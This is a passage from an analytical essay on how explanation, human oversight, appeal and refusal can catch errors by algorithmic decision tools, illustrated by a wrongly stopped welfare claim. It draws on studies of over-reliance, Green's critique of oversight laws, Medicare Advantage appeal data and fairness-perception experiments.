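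On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the tool 84%. People using the tool were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with an explanation of the tool's answer, a difference that could be due to chance. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the tool was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

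Each participant judged 50 reviews, and the tool was wrong about eight of them. If an explanation persuades a reader to accept one more of the 42 right answers and one more of the eight wrong ones, her score stays the same, but she misses an error she would otherwise have caught. In a welfare office, this could mean one more correct decision but also one more person like Elena losing her payments.

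On the book reviews, explanations reduced over-reliance on the tool. When the tool was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these errors unaided, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the tool less. On the beer reviews, it seemed to help if the tool also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when its confidence was low. People then did better on its errors than with a one-sided explanation, though their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

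These results suggest that an explanation helps against wrong advice when it points to something people can check for themselves, though even that may not be enough. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and co-authors asked hospital clinicians to diagnose the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw a tool's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The tool was accurate in some cases and systematically biased in others.

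According to pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw the standard tool's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not reduce that loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations should have revealed the bias and gave clinicians a reason to reject the predictions, but their accuracy did not recover.

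In Jabbour's later deferral experiment, hiding the wrong predictions instead of explaining them restored part of the lost accuracy. This is some evidence that refusal can work where explanation fails, although no hospital could hide every wrong prediction.

Newer results are broadly similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians and other users, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a tool's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was about seven correct readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant.

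Another of the eight studies gave 118 people different kinds of explanation. They rated counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the tool to give another answer, highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings don't show whether people can spot a wrong answer, and the participants were not medical experts.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so its results can't show whether explanations make people more willing to follow wrong advice.

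Defenders of explanation could reply that these experiments gave the explanations to people who had no further facts. Elena knows that she isn't employed. If the office writes that it will stop her payments next week because its records show she is employed, she will see the mistake at once, whereas a caseworker could read the same sentence and see nothing wrong. This is a good reason to explain outputs to the person assessed as well as to staff. But the explanation protects Elena only because the office waits a week for her reply. If it stops the payments on the day it sends the letter, she can't pay her rent even though she understands the mistake.

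### Green's case against human oversight

Many governments allow tools to influence important decisions as long as a person oversees them. Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on the subject and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and most of these give people a right to human intervention after such a decision.
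- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Ten of these concern American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

He argues that, under all three approaches, people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, and the policies make faulty tools look safe enough to use.

Green supports the claim that people can't do the job partly by citing his experiments with Chen. Participants were poor at judging how accurate a tool's predictions were, were usually wrong about when to depart from its advice, and showed racial bias in how they used it. In a later experiment, seeing a risk score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without realising it. Green cites similar findings about judges and law students.

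The shift in weight is the best evidence for the third premise, because it can affect even a reviewer who rejects the recommendation. Suppose a caseworker sees that the tool rates a claim high-risk. She might look harder for signs of fraud and give less thought to what losing the money would do to the claimant. If she then reduces the payments instead of stopping them, the log will record an override, even though the score influenced her.

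Experienced officials also trust tools too much. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the software's matches correct three times as often as they were. If 20 of 100 matches are right, officers that confident would accept 60, and at least 40 of those would be wrong.

The European Union's TechDispatch on oversight lists 12 common assumptions that it considers flawed, including that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that combining people and machines works better, and that explainable AI improves oversight. It still recommends making a system's decisions explainable. These positions are compatible because a reviewer may need an explanation to do her job but still do it badly after getting one.

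The TechDispatch focuses on real-time oversight, where a reviewer can step in before the output takes effect. This is an advantage over appeal, because a caseworker who finds the missing letter today can prevent a break in Elena's payments.

The main counter-evidence comes from the Allegheny child-welfare hotline. Green acknowledges that call workers there caught many of the tool's errors, but contrasts this with other research in which a tool's errors made experts less accurate. A tool can evidently have little influence when reviewers have good evidence of their own, as the call workers did. Elena's caseworker lacks such evidence because the letter is missing from both the file and the tool's data.

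Reviewers influenced by a tool don't always follow it, and the influence isn't always harmful. Green reports that American judges regularly depart from risk assessments, usually to detain people whom the tool would release. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would have made better decisions if they had let the tool influence them more. The third premise therefore supports withholding an output from reviewers only when they would judge better without it.

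Green's evidence counts against overrides as much as against oversight. He argues that if officials trust a tool so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. It could use the tool only after the public reviewed this justification and the agency received democratic approval.

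In effect, this moves refusal to before the tool is introduced and gives the power to refuse to people who will never see a particular score. It could keep a bad tool out of the welfare office. But it wouldn't help Elena, because even a good tool would make the wrong recommendation if her record were incomplete. An office still needs a way to deal with errors in individual cases after it has approved a tool.

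The second flaw Green identifies concerns blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies had chosen to put such a system into use and so bore more responsibility than the officers.

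The TechDispatch uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and an operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system's reputation. A formal power to override makes it easier to blame the operator. If Elena complains, the office can point out that her caseworker could have rejected the recommendation, even though the caseworker had no way of knowing about the letter.

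### How many people appeal

Green objects to a right to human intervention because people have to ask for it after a decision has already harmed them. Many don't know they can ask, or lack the means to, and a remedy can take a long time.

American health insurance has unusually good data on how often people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

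People appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 reversals, while some 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to the unchallenged denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But if even one in ten of those denials would have been reversed on appeal, another 360,000 should be added, nearly as many as were reversed.

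A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, as Elena's did, though the patient waits for treatment either way. The figures don't separate AI-assisted decisions from the rest, so they are evidence about appeals in general, not about appeals against tools.

How an appeal system works affects how often people win. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives figures for the largest insurers in 2025:

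| Type of insurance | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans, which people buy themselves | 18% | 43% |

In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two types of insurance have no automatic review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. This is plausible, but the three groups differ in many other ways, and the insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals. The 67% doesn't show a fall from 2024, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

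These differences suggest that the best answer to the fourth premise is that lateness and dependence on the person harmed are features of particular appeal systems, which an office can change. It could keep paying Elena until it has decided her appeal, or send every decision to stop payments to an independent reviewer without waiting for an appeal. The first change removes most of the harm from delay but leads to some overpayments. The second removes the burden of starting an appeal. But an automatic review before the decision takes effect is closer to a rule that a second person must consent to the tool's recommendation than to an appeal.

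Unlike oversight, appeal also lets the person most likely to know what is missing supply it. An independent reviewer with Elena's incomplete file could repeat the mistake, but a copy of the letter from Elena would quickly correct it.

### What people consider fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanation, oversight and appeal in one experiment. Their 267 participants read about Kim, an invented applicant whose request for a loan a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. There were 24 versions of the story, which combined four differences:

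- Kim either got no explanation, or learned how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result.
- The process was either fully automatic, or a bank employee checked decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Kim could not contest the rejection, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide again with the same information.
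- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

Participants then rated the fairness of the information, the procedure and the whole process. Explanations raised ratings of the information, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The option to contest raised ratings of the procedure, accounting for 14% on the same measure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure. The ratings were about seven times more probable if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Further analysis suggested that human oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

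This is weaker evidence against oversight than it appears. The bank employee checked only low-confidence decisions, which resembles deferral more than the full review that many laws are meant to provide. Participants may therefore have thought of the process as automatic in both versions. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the story already included some. Another 47 valued a fast decision, which more human involvement would make harder to provide.

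An appeal also gave Kim less of a voice in the process than the overall ratings suggest. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that contesting a decision might work better as a conversation than as a form to fill in.

None of the versions let Kim refuse the algorithm, although some people would want to. In a preliminary study with 58 participants, 28 said they would contest the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 said they would contest the use of AI itself. Appealing the result would give those 10 very little of what they want unless it led to a new decision made without the tool.

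Perceived fairness doesn't show whether a process corrects errors. Participants rated the two kinds of appeal similarly for procedural fairness, but they would lead to opposite results for Elena. If she can send new information, she sends a copy of the letter and the office restores her payments. A different person who reviews the same incomplete file is likely to reach the same conclusion as before.

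A feeling of fairness can make errors harder to catch. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) found that explanations changed how fair people thought a tool was, and that these perceptions were related to how closely people followed it, but that the explanations did not enable them to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Kim's story also concerned somebody else's loan. People who have lost their own money may judge the same process more harshly, and that experiment can't show how many of them would appeal.

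### Elena's claim under each mechanism

The table shows what each safeguard could do about the missing letter. Refusal takes up several rows because its mechanisms differ so much.

| Safeguard | Who can catch the error | When | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the caseworker | The caseworker, if she doubts the employment entry and checks it | Before the payments stop | The office, for the time the check takes |
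| Explanation to Elena | Elena | Before, if the office waits for her reply; otherwise after | Elena, who has to find a copy of the letter |
| Oversight | A reviewer who looks beyond the file | Before | The office |
| Appeal | Elena | After | Elena, at €300 a month until the office decides |
| Override | The caseworker, if something makes her suspicious | Before | The office, and the caseworker if she fears blame |
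| Deferral | Software that compares the entry with tax data | Before | The office, which has to decide the claim by hand |
| Postponement | Elena, if the office asks her before it shows the recommendation | Before | The office, for one call per claim |
| Opt-out | Probably nobody | – | Elena, if opting out means a longer wait |

Several refusal mechanisms would do little to help in Elena's case. A deferral rule based on confidence would not help, because the tool is confident. Checking for blank fields would not help much either, because the end date is also blank for everyone who still has a job. The software would have to detect that Elena's employer has reported no wages since March. If Elena had opted out, as some laws allow in other settings, a caseworker would have decided without the tool but with the same database. The caseworker would also rely on that database if she were asked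 for her own judgement before seeing the recommendation.

The most reliable mechanism is to postpone the recommendation until Elena has confirmed or corrected the facts. Suppose the tool recommends stopping 200 people's payments in a month, and ten of those recommendations are wrong because a record is missing. Calling all 200 takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. If everyone answers and the calls catch all ten errors, that is five hours for every wrongful stop prevented.

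Without the calls, the office saves those 50 hours and the ten claimants lose money. If they appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do, about one of them will appeal. If her appeal takes three months, she goes without €900 in the meantime. The other nine lose €32,400 between them over a year, unless somebody finds the missing records for another reason. An office that counts only staff time will conclude that appeals are the cheaper safeguard, because it leaves out the claimants' losses, which are most of the cost.

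### What refusal needs from explanation and appeal

A caseworker needs to know what a recommendation is based on to refuse it sensibly. If the only explanation is "high risk of overpayment", she has no reason to call Elena, but "the score is high because the record shows current employment, last updated in February" gives her something to check. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that she will often fail to check it anyway, so it makes sense to send the explanation to Elena as well.

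Refusing a whole tool requires a different kind of explanation. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people who want to contest a system need to know why an organisation developed and introduced it, as well as how it reached a particular result. Elena's office might learn this way that the designers had decided to treat every job without an end date as current, which would be a good reason to withhold the tool's output for people who have recently lost a job. An explanation of a single score would not reveal that the designers had made this choice for every claimant.

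Appeals have to correct the errors that refusal did not prevent. To appeal effectively, people need more than a deadline and an address. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people want help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and a clear account of who is responsible for what. An adviser who reads the letter with Elena and tells her which document to send would meet the first two needs.

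Successful appeals can also show an office when to refuse the tool in future, provided it records why each appeal succeeded. The office restored Elena's payments because the tool had relied on a job with no end date. If it records that reason and sees it in five other appeals that month, it can withhold similar recommendations until someone has checked the facts. It can also search its past decisions for the same fault and restore the payments of people who never appealed.
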